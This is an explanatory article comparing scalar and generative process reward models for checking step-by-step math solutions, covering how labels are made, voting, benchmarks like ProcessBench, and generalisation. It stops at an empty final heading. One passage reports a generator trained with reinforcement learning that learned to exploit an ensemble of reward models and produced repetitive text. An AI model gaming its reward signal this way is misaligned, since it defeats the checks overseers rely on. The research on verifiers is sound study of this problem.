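# Scalar and generative process reward models: generalisation and the use of test-time compute

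## How a language model is trained to score steps of reasoning

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to judge each step of a written solution, not only its final answer. It is a kind of verifier, a model that judges the work of another model, the generator. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where the generator writes out its reasoning line by line and the final answer can be checked against an answer key.

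One mistake ruins a long calculation, but if a language model attempts the same problem a hundred times, some of the attempts will often be right. A second model, called a verifier, could raise accuracy by picking out the correct attempts, without any change to the model that generates them. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tested this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using GSM8K, their new collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. Their generator produced 100 solutions to each test problem, the verifier scored each one, and the system returned the solution with the highest score. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model used this way slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy rose with the number of attempts up to about 400 and then fell, probably because a large enough search finds wrong solutions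 that the verifier scores highly.

### Grading the answer or grading the steps

Take a small problem. A shop buys 4 crates of 12 apples, throws away 18 bruised ones and packs the rest equally into 2 boxes. How many apples go in each box? Suppose a generator writes:

1. 4 × 12 = 48 apples.
2. 48 − 18 = 32 apples left.
3. 32 ÷ 2 = 16 apples in each box.

Step 2 is wrong (30 apples are left), and so the answer is 16 when it should be 15.

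An outcome reward model, or ORM, learns to judge whether a whole solution reaches the right answer. Its training label for this solution is "incorrect". A computer can produce this label by comparing the solution's answer, 16, with the correct answer, 15, but the label doesn't show which step is wrong. If the generator had made a second mistake in step 3 and written 32 ÷ 2 = 15, the label would have been "correct" despite both errors. Correct answers with faulty reasoning are rare on easy problems and common on hard ones. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people with doctoral-level mathematics checked model-written solutions. Among solutions with the right final answer, they found errors in 3.5% for GSM8K and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems.

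A PRM learns from a label on each step. Here step 1 is correct and step 2 is not. Step 3 is harder to label because the division is correct but the number going into it is wrong. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, labelled a step correct only if everything up to that point was correct, which makes step 3 incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, stopped labelling at the first error, and much later work has done the same. A PRM trained that way gets no labels for steps after a mistake, so its training doesn't determine what it should output for step 3.

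It was at first unclear whether step labels were worth the effort. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found little difference on GSM8K. When the verifier chose among 96 solutions, the final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with an ORM and 14.1% with a PRM. Their ORM had also learned to check steps to some extent, since its scores agreed better with the step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then used far more labels and a harder dataset, MATH, and found that the PRM did clearly better. On science and mathematics exam questions too recent for either verifier to have seen, their PRM picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and their ORM 63.8%. The two models had been trained on different solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole difference, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions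 and changed only the labels.

### From predicting words to putting out a number

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that state into a probability for every possible next token. The usual way to build a scalar PRM is to replace this last layer with a value head, a much smaller component that turns the same state into a single number. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models with a head of two linear layers, which they trained on the last token of each step. The state at that token depends only on the text up to that point. The score for step 2 is therefore based on the problem, step 1 and step 2, and one pass over the solution gives a score for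 every step.

Training pushes the scores towards the labels. Write y for a step's label (1 if correct, 0 if not) and r for the model's score, between 0 and 1. The cross-entropy loss is

loss = − Σ [ y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r) ]

with the sum running over the labelled steps. Suppose the model scores step 1 at 0.95 and step 2 at 0.20. The loss is −log 0.95 − log 0.80, or about 0.27. If it had given the faulty step 2 a score of 0.90, the loss would have been about 2.35, nearly all of it from that one step. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to bring this figure down over hundreds of thousands of solutions.

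Some PRMs score steps without a value head. Lightman and colleagues kept the word-predicting layer and trained the model to predict one label token after each step; the score is the probability of that token. Papers disagree on what to call such models. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts Lightman's PRM as "discriminative", the common word for scalar, while *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) calls it "generative" because it is trained to predict the next token. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "direct generative PRM" for nearly the same design, in which the model answers "Yes" or "No" as its next word and the probability of "Yes" is the score. All of these models, with or without a value head, judge a step without writing any reasoning first.

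### One score for the whole solution

To compare solutions, a system has to combine each solution's step scores into one score. For example, the PRM might give the steps of the flawed apple solution 0.95, 0.20 and 0.60, and those of a correct solution to the same problem 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92.

| Rule | Flawed solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.90 |
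| Last step | 0.60 | 0.92 |

All the rules score the correct solution higher here, though the last-step rule does so by a much smaller margin. The product can be read as the probability that every step is correct. It is slightly biased against long solutions, because ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and three give 0.86. In practice, the choice of rule often makes little difference. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, found only marginal differences between minimum, average, product and last step. Whether the choice matters more than this depends on what the step labels measured.

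### Where step labels come from

People supplied the first large set of step labels, PRM800K, released in 2023. OpenAI paid labellers to mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. A correct step that was easy to verify counted as positive if it made progress and neutral if it did not; every other step was negative. The labellers could see the final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not be tied to one method. The researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current PRM rated highly, since these were certain to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, especially for harder problems.

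Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, showed how to do without the labellers. Cut a solution off after step t, have a model finish it N times, and count how many of the endings reach the known answer. With aⱼ for the answer of the j-th ending and a* for the known answer, the Monte Carlo label of the step is

y = (1/N) · Σⱼ 1[aⱼ = a*]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This fraction is the soft label. The hard label is 1 if any ending at all reaches the answer and 0 if none does. Finish the apple problem eight times from step 1, and perhaps six endings arrive at 15, for a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. From "32 apples left", probably none will, and both labels are 0. (If one ending notices the slip and repairs it, the hard label for a wrong step becomes 1, which is one way noise gets in.) Wang and colleagues used eight endings per step and labelled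 some 440,000 solutions without a single annotator.

A soft Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of success from a step onward rather than the step's correctness, so step 1 gets 0.75 even though it is correct. The aggregation rule therefore matters, because forecasts made at successive steps overlap. Multiplying them counts the same doubt repeatedly, while the forecast at the last step already covers the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues found that the last-step score picked solutions best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on human or model-written labels. They also found that in four open-source PRMs the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that a PRM scored by its minimum can end up working much like an ORM.

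A third option is to prompt a strong language model to label each step. *VersaPRM* (2025) does this with the labels GOOD, OK and BAD, under instructions much like OpenAI's, including the rule that a step which is hard to verify gets the lowest label. Such labels can be less reliable for some kinds of step than for others. For *PRO-Step* (2026), a PRM for systems that search documents before answering, the team checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with their labelling model on 84% of steps. A second audit, by a frontier model, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that state an answer but only 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning, which were just a tenth of that sample but make up most of a solution in mathematics.

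When a step can be written in formal logic, software can determine whether it is correct. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) rewrites each step as a separate logical claim and checks it with Z3, an automatic solver. Another method, consensus filtering, compares two imperfect sources of labels. Zhang's team kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a judging model put the first error in the same place. About 40% of their 860,000 examples remained, and the PRM trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on the full Monte Carlo set.

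### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-N: sample N solutions, score them all and keep the highest. The method to beat is self-consistency, which needs no verifier and takes the most common final answer among the N. Score-weighted voting combines the two by adding up the scores of all the solutions that share an answer. The methods can disagree completely. Suppose six attempts at the apple problem come out as follows:

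| Final answer | Scores of the solutions that reach it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.11, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.79, 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 18 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Self-consistency returns 16, the most common answer. Best-of-N returns 18, because one bad solution has fooled the PRM. Only the weighted vote gets 15.

In practice, the weighted vote does not always do best. With 256 solutions per problem from the DeepSeek-67B model, Wang and colleagues got 45.4% on MATH from self-consistency, 47.0% from best-of-N and 48.1% from the weighted vote, but on GSM8K the weighted vote (92.5%) did slightly worse than best-of-N (93.3%). Lightman and colleagues noticed no gain from weighting. The weights may be part of the reason, because a raw score between 0 and 1 cannot count against an answer. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) derives the best weights and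 finds that poor solutions should get large negative ones.

A PRM can also guide a solution while it is being generated. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) describes guided beam search, in which the generator proposes several versions of the next step, the PRM scores them, and only the best few are kept. In the apple problem, "48 − 18 = 32" would score lower than "48 − 18 = 30" and be dropped before step 3. In an early attempt at step-by-step selection, Uesato and colleagues reported 1 to 2 points more error than from ranking finished solutions. Later versions have done better. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model with PRM-guided search comes close to a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family on three mathematics datasets.

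All of these methods use generator compute, the computation used to produce solutions at test time. Checking the solutions uses verifier compute. A scalar PRM needs a small, fixed amount of it, equal to one pass over the text.

The remaining use of a PRM is to train the generator itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes solutions, receives rewards and shifts towards the solutions that scored higher. An outcome reward arrives only at the end, so it gives little information about which steps deserve credit. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute the difficulty of assigning credit to this sparseness. A PRM gives a reward at the end of every step. When Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with step rewards, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% with rewards from an ORM. An error in the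 PRM does more harm here than in best-of-N, because the generator learns from it.

### How researchers measure a PRM

Best-of-N accuracy was long the usual test of a PRM, but it only checks final answers. ProcessBench instead tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that the solution has no errors. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions by twelve generators to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. At least three experts had to agree on where the first error was, and the team discarded roughly 30% of the solutions because the experts could not agree.

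A scalar PRM only scores steps, so to find the first error, researchers set a threshold and take the first step that scores below it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. The apple solution's steps score 0.95, 0.20 and 0.60, so the PRM's answer is step 2, which is correct. An answer of step 3 would have earned no credit, even though the solution is flawed. For some models, Zheng's team picked the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K part of the benchmark and used it for the rest, so a low score on the harder parts may partly reflect a threshold that does not suit them.

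The headline figure is an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of two accuracies: A on flawed solutions and B on correct ones.

F1 = 2AB / (A + B)

A model that finds the first error in 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones has an F1 of 2 × 60 × 90 / 150 = 72, while the ordinary average of the two percentages is 75. The difference grows as the two percentages move further apart. A model that declares every solution correct has an F1 of 0, although its ordinary average is 50. Papers usually report the F1 for each of the four problem sets, followed by the average of the four.

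Best-of-N and ProcessBench can rank the same PRMs in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues trained scalar PRMs from one base model on different labels. Training on 264,000 human-labelled examples gave an average F1 of 56.5 on ProcessBench. Training on 860,000 solutions gave 46.5 with labels from a judging model and 40.1 with Monte Carlo labels. In best-of-8 selection the order reversed, with 64.9% for the human labels, 65.3% for the judging model's and 65.9% for Monte Carlo. These scores differ by at most one point, and self-consistency beat all three at 66.2%, so the reversal may be partly chance. Still, a test that checks only final answers doesn't reward a PRM for marking down solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, and a claim that one PRM is better than another is hard to interpret without knowing the test used.

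### How the dispute began

Until 2024 nearly everyone built PRMs as classifiers that score steps. That year several groups published generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning about a solution before giving a verdict. In December Zheng's team reported that the best general-purpose models, merely prompted to write a critique, beat the open-source PRMs then available. In April 2025 Zhao and colleagues argued explicitly against scalar PRMs, saying that they generalise poorly, make no use of a language model's ability to write, and cannot improve their judgement by using more computation at test time. Khalifa and colleagues made much the same complaints that month and added that scalar PRMs need too many labels. Both groups proposed generative PRMs instead, which differ from scalar PRMs in three ways: the verdict is a word rather than the output of a value head, written reasoning comes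 before it, and the system can sample that reasoning several times and average the verdicts. An improvement could come from any of these changes, and it is impossible to tell which from a comparison that makes all three at once.

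## What the design of a scalar scorer rules out

The case against scalar PRMs starts from their construction, not their benchmark scores. If it is sound, better training data will not fix the problem. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, set out most of it for verifiers that judge whole solutions, and Zhao and colleagues and Khalifa and colleagues later applied it to PRMs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, gave a version for reward models, which score responses to any kind of request. Put together, the argument has four premises:

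1. Pretraining teaches a language model to write, and a scalar PRM wastes this ability because it drops the word-predicting layer.
2. Some mistakes only come to light when a checker works through the step, and a scalar PRM cannot write out any working.
3. A scalar PRM gives the same score every time it runs, so averaging several scores achieves nothing.
4. A scalar PRM spends no more computation on a hard step than on an easy one of the same length.

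The weaknesses that Zhao's and Khalifa's teams reported, including poor generalisation and the need for many labels, are therefore built into the design. The papers differ in how strongly they state the limit on computation. Zhao and colleagues write that training a PRM as a classifier "inherently prevents" it from using more computation to judge better, while Liu and colleagues write that repeated sampling fails for scalar models "in most cases".

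### Four ways to compute a score

Let x be the problem together with the solution up to the step being judged, and let h(x) be the model's internal state at the last token. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and w is the weights of a one-layer value head.

| Verifier | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar PRM | σ(w · h(x)) | |
| Direct generative PRM | P("Yes" given x) | The output is a word |
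| Generative PRM | P("Yes" given x and v), with v sampled from the model | The model writes reasoning v before its verdict |
| Generative PRM with verdict voting | (1/K) · Σᵢ P("Yes" given x and vᵢ) | The model writes K pieces of reasoning and the system averages the verdicts |

Suppose a generative PRM checks "48 − 18 = 32" four times and gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 and 0.04. The average is 0.26, so the step fails even though the reasoning in one check led to a high score. The result was closer in a real case from Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, where a solution simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2 instead of 3x/2 − 13. Their scalar verifier scored the solution 0.827. Their generative verifier's average was 0.438, probably because the reasoning in many of its checks missed the error.

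Each premise relates to one or more of the changes in the table. The complaint about the unused word-predicting layer concerns the form of the output, the one about missing working concerns written reasoning, and the one about identical scores concerns sampling. Extra computation for a hard step can come from longer reasoning or more samples. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues normally compare a scalar verifier with the bottom row at K = 32, which combines all three changes. The full model of Zhao and colleagues has a further advantage not included in the table, because it writes and runs short programs to do some of its arithmetic.

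### The value head and what pretraining taught

The top two rows of the table are nearly the same calculation. The word-predicting layer holds a list of weights for every word. Call the lists for "Yes" and "No" u_yes and u_no. If these two words take up almost all the probability, then

P("Yes" given x) ≈ σ((u_yes − u_no) · h(x))

This is a value head with w = u_yes − u_no. The difference is in the initial weights, which pretraining has already shaped in a direct generative PRM but which are usually random in a value head.

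A randomly initialised head could damage the pretrained model. Early in training, the corrections that flow back from the head depend more on its random weights than on the text, and they alter the internal states that pretraining built up. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in reward models trained on pairs of responses, each pair labelled with the better one. It compared a fully trained model with one in which the pretrained model was frozen and only the head was trained. With 8,000 training pairs, the frozen model picked the better response 68.8% of the time on HHH-Alignment, a test set unlike the training data, and the fully trained model did so 65.1% of the time. That difference is only about eight of the test set's 221 comparisons, and the two models tied on MT-Bench, a second unfamiliar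 test set. With 400,000 pairs, the fully trained model did better on HHH-Alignment, by 73.4% to 66.4%.

Their remedy keeps the word-predicting layer during training. It reads the same internal states as the value head and goes on learning to predict text:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss on scores) + α · (loss on text)

with α = 0.01. At test time the model still puts out one number after one pass. Accuracy on HHH-Alignment rose from 73.4% to 79.8% with 400,000 training pairs and from 70.3% to 78.7% with 40,000. The gains on MT-Bench were 2 to 4 points. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the results were erratic. With 40,000 pairs, the remedy lifted a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters from 57.9% to 78.6% but lowered a Gemma model with 2 billion from 64.8% to 61.5%. A simpler one-layer head brought the Gemma model up to 77.0%.

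The extra loss probably does more than protect old skills. It was computed on the preferred responses, and when Yang and colleagues used ordinary pretraining text instead, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was almost as high with 400,000 pairs (79.2%) but only 74.5% with 40,000. With little data, part of the benefit therefore seems to come from extra training on good answers. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues train their generative verifiers on a similar mixture of verdicts and correct solutions, and count this as an advantage of the generative design. Yang's results suggest that a scalar model can have much the same advantage, though the effect may differ for models trained on labels for reasoning steps rather than preferences between responses.

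Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, asked when a value head generalises better than a score based on word probabilities. The alternative they studied most closely is the implicit reward model, which scores a response y to a prompt by how much more likely it has become during training:

r = β · log [ P_trained(y given prompt) / P_original(y given prompt) ]

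Here β is a constant. Some PRMs, including EurusPRM, work this way. The researchers trained both types from the same six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 pairs of chat responses. They then measured how often each type ranked the better response higher.

| Test data | Value head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same responses, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
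| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The mathematics explains the first two rows. Assume that training changes only the last layer. Then one training pair changes the value head's score for a new response in proportion to

h(new) · [h(better) − h(worse)]

so the score rises if the new response's internal state is more like that of the better response. Internal states largely reflect meaning, and a paraphrase has nearly the same meaning. The implicit reward also depends on which exact words two responses share, and training can push down the score of a good response because its wording is different. In a small experiment, the researchers trained models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Both types learned the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases the value head was still always right, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time. Razin and colleagues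 leave open why the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics instead, both types were close to chance on chat and code.

These results don't show that value heads beat generative verifiers, because an implicit reward model doesn't generate a judgement of whether a response is right. The paper also tests a closer comparison, a model that outputs "Yes" or "No" without reasoning. That model behaved much like the value head. It handled the paraphrases perfectly in the small experiment, and in the larger ones it was also more robust to rewording than the implicit reward. This is to be expected, since the formulas for the value head and the "Yes" or "No" model are nearly identical. If generative PRMs judge better than scalar ones, outputting a word instead of a number is unlikely to be the main reason.

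### What a model can check without writing

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once but needs the output of the layer before it, which limits how many steps a model can compute in one pass when each step depends on the previous one. Generating text lets the model exceed this limit, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers.

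Suppose five cups stand in a row and we have a long list of swaps to apply to them. The obvious way to find the final order is to make the swaps one by one. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer can compute depending on how many tokens it may write before it answers. The results below are for an input of n tokens.

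| Tokens written first | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most, problems that a computer can solve with about log n bits of memory |
| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading, including the cups |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

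These results imply that a transformer that answers immediately cannot track the cups through lists of every length unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which most theorists believe they are not. The results on what transformers can do by writing more before answering assume a slightly idealised transformer, with a modified normalisation step and attention that spreads evenly over the tokens it selects.

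Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved related results for transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of digits. With T written steps, such a model can carry out any calculation that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Three seem to require steps in sequence: combining a series of permutations (the cup puzzle), squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a logic circuit. A few layers were enough for these when the models wrote out steps, but models that didn't write needed many layers or failed. The fourth task was modular addition, in which a model can combine all the inputs at once. For its simplest case, deciding whether a sum is odd or even, one layer was enough without writing.

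A PRM's task is easier than that of these models, because the generator has already written out its working. If a solution to the cup puzzle gives the order after every swap, a checker only has to compare each line with the one before, and it can make all the comparisons at once. If the solution gives only the final order, the checker has to work through every swap itself. The theory is therefore a reason to worry about steps that leave a lot out ("after simplifying, we get…"), but it hardly applies to a step like 48 − 18 = 32.

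Razin and colleagues tested how well a model can check a complete answer without generating any text. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to recognise whether a proposed route through a network of ten points visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is hard in large networks, but checking one only requires confirming that every point appears once and every link exists. With a value head, the model ranked a valid route above an invalid one 98% of the time on networks it had not seen. The implicit reward version did so 99.3% of the time, but it failed to generate a single valid route.

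The theorems also concern what happens as inputs grow while the number of layers stays fixed. A PRM with dozens of layers may have more than it needs for any single step of a school problem. The theory doesn't guarantee that a verifier trained to write will write anything useful, since it shows only that suitable parameters exist. A short comment before the verdict would not help much even in principle, since Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of written steps makes solvable. Everything here applies equally to a direct generative PRM.

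Scalar verifiers sometimes fail at checks that their design allows. In an example from Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for buying both. The solution overlooks the word "each" and charges $8 for the pair instead of $16. Their scalar verifier scored the solution 0.999 and their generative verifier scored it 0.0015. The check takes two short calculations, which a few layers can easily do, so the scalar verifier could have learned to do it but had not. Written reasoning may have helped because the model had practised small written steps so much in pretraining. If so, the advantage comes from what models learn easily, and only experiments can show how large it is or whether more labels would remove it.

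### Running the scorer again

A scalar PRM is normally deterministic at test time. The same text produces the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the average of 32 runs is no better than one run. Repetition does not help a direct generative PRM either, because the system can read off the exact probability of "Yes", and drawing "Yes" or "No" 32 times would only give a rough estimate of it. For sampling to help, the model has to write out reasoning that varies between runs before it gives a verdict. Some models, which Liu and colleagues call semi-scalar, write a critique and then output a number as the verdict.

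Averaging also depends on each verdict being more likely right than wrong. If each verdict is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If a step misleads the verifier and each verdict is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, worse than a single verdict. Real verdicts come from one model and tend to share mistakes, so the gain is smaller than this calculation suggests. Experiments still find gains from voting. For example, it helped the 7-billion-parameter PRM of Zhao and colleagues outperform a scalar PRM ten times its size on ProcessBench.

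Some of the gain from voting may come from breaking ties rather than from better judgement. The reward models of Liu and colleagues output whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so two responses can easily tie. Adding up k scores gives about k times as many possible totals, which breaks many of the ties. A scalar PRM would gain little from this because its scores are already finely graded.

An ordinary scalar PRM does use the same amount of computation on easy and hard problems when the solutions are the same length. A transformer needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a scalar PRM with 7 billion parameters uses about 7 trillion operations on a 500-token solution, whether it is a shopping sum or an Olympiad proof. A generative PRM also has to read the solution, and then needs more computation for every token it writes. The trained verifiers of Khalifa and colleagues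 mostly write between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, which would add 14 to 70 trillion operations for a model of this size.

A model that can write more on hard problems doesn't necessarily use the extra tokens well. Khalifa and colleagues also examined a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model prompted, but not yet trained, to check solutions. Its accurate checks were usually shorter than 3,000 tokens. The inaccurate ones varied more in length, with a cluster at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens, often because the model was repeating itself.

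These limits apply to verifier compute. Scalar PRMs have always been able to use more generator compute, through best-of-N and guided search, so it would be wrong to say that they cannot scale at test time. Khalifa and colleagues make the narrower claim that only generative PRMs let a system increase both generator and verifier compute at once. With a scalar PRM, going from 8 sampled solutions to 64 takes eight times as much checking in total, but each solution still gets a single pass.

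Written reasoning can also explain a mistake to the generator, whereas a low scalar score only marks the step where something went wrong. Zhao and colleagues pass their PRM's comments on rejected steps back to the generator, which then revises its solution.

### How a scalar PRM could use more computation

The simplest way around a scalar model's fixed score is to train several models and average their scores. Yang and colleagues trained three reward models that differed only in their random seeds. With 400,000 training pairs, averaging raised accuracy from 73.4% to 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and from 71.2% to 73.7% on MT-Bench, using three times the verifier compute. With 40,000 pairs, the gains were about 2 points on each benchmark. So scalar models can use extra compute to make better judgements, contrary to the strongest form of the argument.

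Adding a vote to an ensemble means training another model, though. This took about 30 hours on one graphics processor for a 2-billion-parameter model and 94 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one, even with the smaller training set. A generative PRM gets another vote by sampling again. Yang's single model with the extra text loss also beat the three-model ensemble on HHH-Alignment, with 79.8%, and nearly matched it on MT-Bench. Ensembles did not reliably withstand reinforcement learning either. A generator trained to maximise the lowest of the three scores learned to exploit them and often produced repetitive text.

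Dropout can vary the scores without the need to train several models. It switches off a random selection of the network's connections on each pass, normally only during training. If it stays on at test time, the model gives a slightly different score on every run, and the spread of the scores can serve as a rough measure of uncertainty. Averaging these scores may not improve on a single score with dropout switched off, because that score already approximates the average over all the random selections. Neither dropout nor an ensemble allows longer chains of calculation, since every pass still goes through the same number of layers.

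Repeating layers would address that limit directly. A looped transformer passes its internal states through the same layers several times before it answers, and it could use more rounds for a harder step. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) is one theoretical comparison of this hidden computation with written reasoning. In the analysis of Li and colleagues, the number of layers caps the number of dependent steps, so each extra round should raise the cap. A looped scalar PRM would still give the same score on every run with the same number of rounds, but it could use more computation without sampling. However, it would have to learn what to do in the extra rounds, and pretraining text is full of written working to imitate but has no examples of good hidden computation.

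## How scalar models score outside their training data

Scalar PRMs have often done badly on problems harder than the ones they trained on, on solutions by an unfamiliar generator, and on subjects other than mathematics. Critics cite these results as well as the models' design, but several of the models with the worst scores also had the noisiest training labels.

### Harder problems

Zhao and colleagues collected these ProcessBench F1 scores for released scalar PRMs. After the average, the problem sets run from easiest to hardest:

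| Scalar PRM | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |

Skywork-PRM-7B scores 50 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained on consensus-filtered labels, scores 16 points lower. Both PRMs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the difference comes from their later training.

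Harder problems explain some of the fall. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to critique solutions, drops 10.8 points between the same two sets, from 93.2 to 82.4, and a loss of 16 points is not much worse. The Olympiad problems also may not be new to the Qwen PRMs, whose training solutions came from about 500,000 problems.

A low F1 can also come from rejecting too many correct solutions or from missing too many errors. On Omni-MATH, Skywork-PRM-7B accepts only 41.9% of correct solutions and finds the first error in 14.0% of flawed ones. Another scalar model, with an F1 of 7.7, accepts 95.0% of correct solutions but finds the first error in only 4.0% of flawed ones. A different threshold might improve either score, and the method for choosing thresholds varies between papers. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the threshold that works best on the MATH part of ProcessBench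 for three of its PRMs, while *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, tunes one for each subject. Small differences between scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Solutions from another generator

Each generator has its own style and typical mistakes. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) call a PRM "on-policy" if it was trained on solutions from the generator it now checks, and "offline" if it was trained on another model's. Training a new PRM for every generator takes a lot of compute, so they tested how well existing ones transfer. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, search guided by Skywork's or Qwen's PRMs improved a lot as the compute budget grew. Search guided by Math-Shepherd's PRM or two RLHFlow PRMs remained poor and even did worse than self-consistency.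 These weaker PRMs usually did better in best-of-N, probably because a bad score early in a search can make it permanently drop the correct path.

The researchers' explanation, that the solutions were unfamiliar, doesn't fully account for the pattern. Qwen's PRMs were trained only on solutions by Qwen models and still helped with Llama's. The RLHFlow PRMs did not help, even though they started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, but they were trained on solutions by other models. They are also among the worst models on ProcessBench. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that search accuracy on MATH rises with a PRM's measured ability to judge steps, so the PRMs that transferred badly may simply be weak overall.

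The training generator's influence is clearer in the length of solutions. The two RLHFlow PRMs share a base model but learned from the solutions of different generators, which averaged 237 and 333 tokens. Search with the second PRM produced nearly twice as many tokens as search with the first. One problem was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Search with the first PRM quickly reached an incorrect answer, 660, and the PRM gave the step that produced it a score of 0.87. Search with the second PRM tried one candidate after another and reached the correct answer, 2220.

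A PRM can also score solutions to familiar problems inaccurately. In another example, triangle DEF has a right angle at E, with EF = 7 and sin D = 0.7. The solution used the equation sin D = EF/DE to get DE = 10. But 10 is the length of the hypotenuse DF, and DE is √51, or about 7.1. The PRM scored the wrong equation at 0.90 and the final answer at 0.99. Liu, Gao and colleagues found such failures both on problems from AIME 2024, a competition the PRM had not trained on, and on problems from MATH, which it had trained on.

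A scalar PRM can also lose its advantage over self-consistency when a stronger model writes the solutions. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to pick the best of eight solutions on seven benchmarks. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the PRM reached 67.6% and self-consistency 66.2%. With a 72-billion-parameter generator, the PRM reached 69.9%, slightly below self-consistency at 70.2%, while a 72-billion-parameter scalar PRM reached 70.7%. The training data included solutions by 72-billion-parameter models, so unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation, but the larger generator's mistakes may be harder to spot.

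### Other subjects

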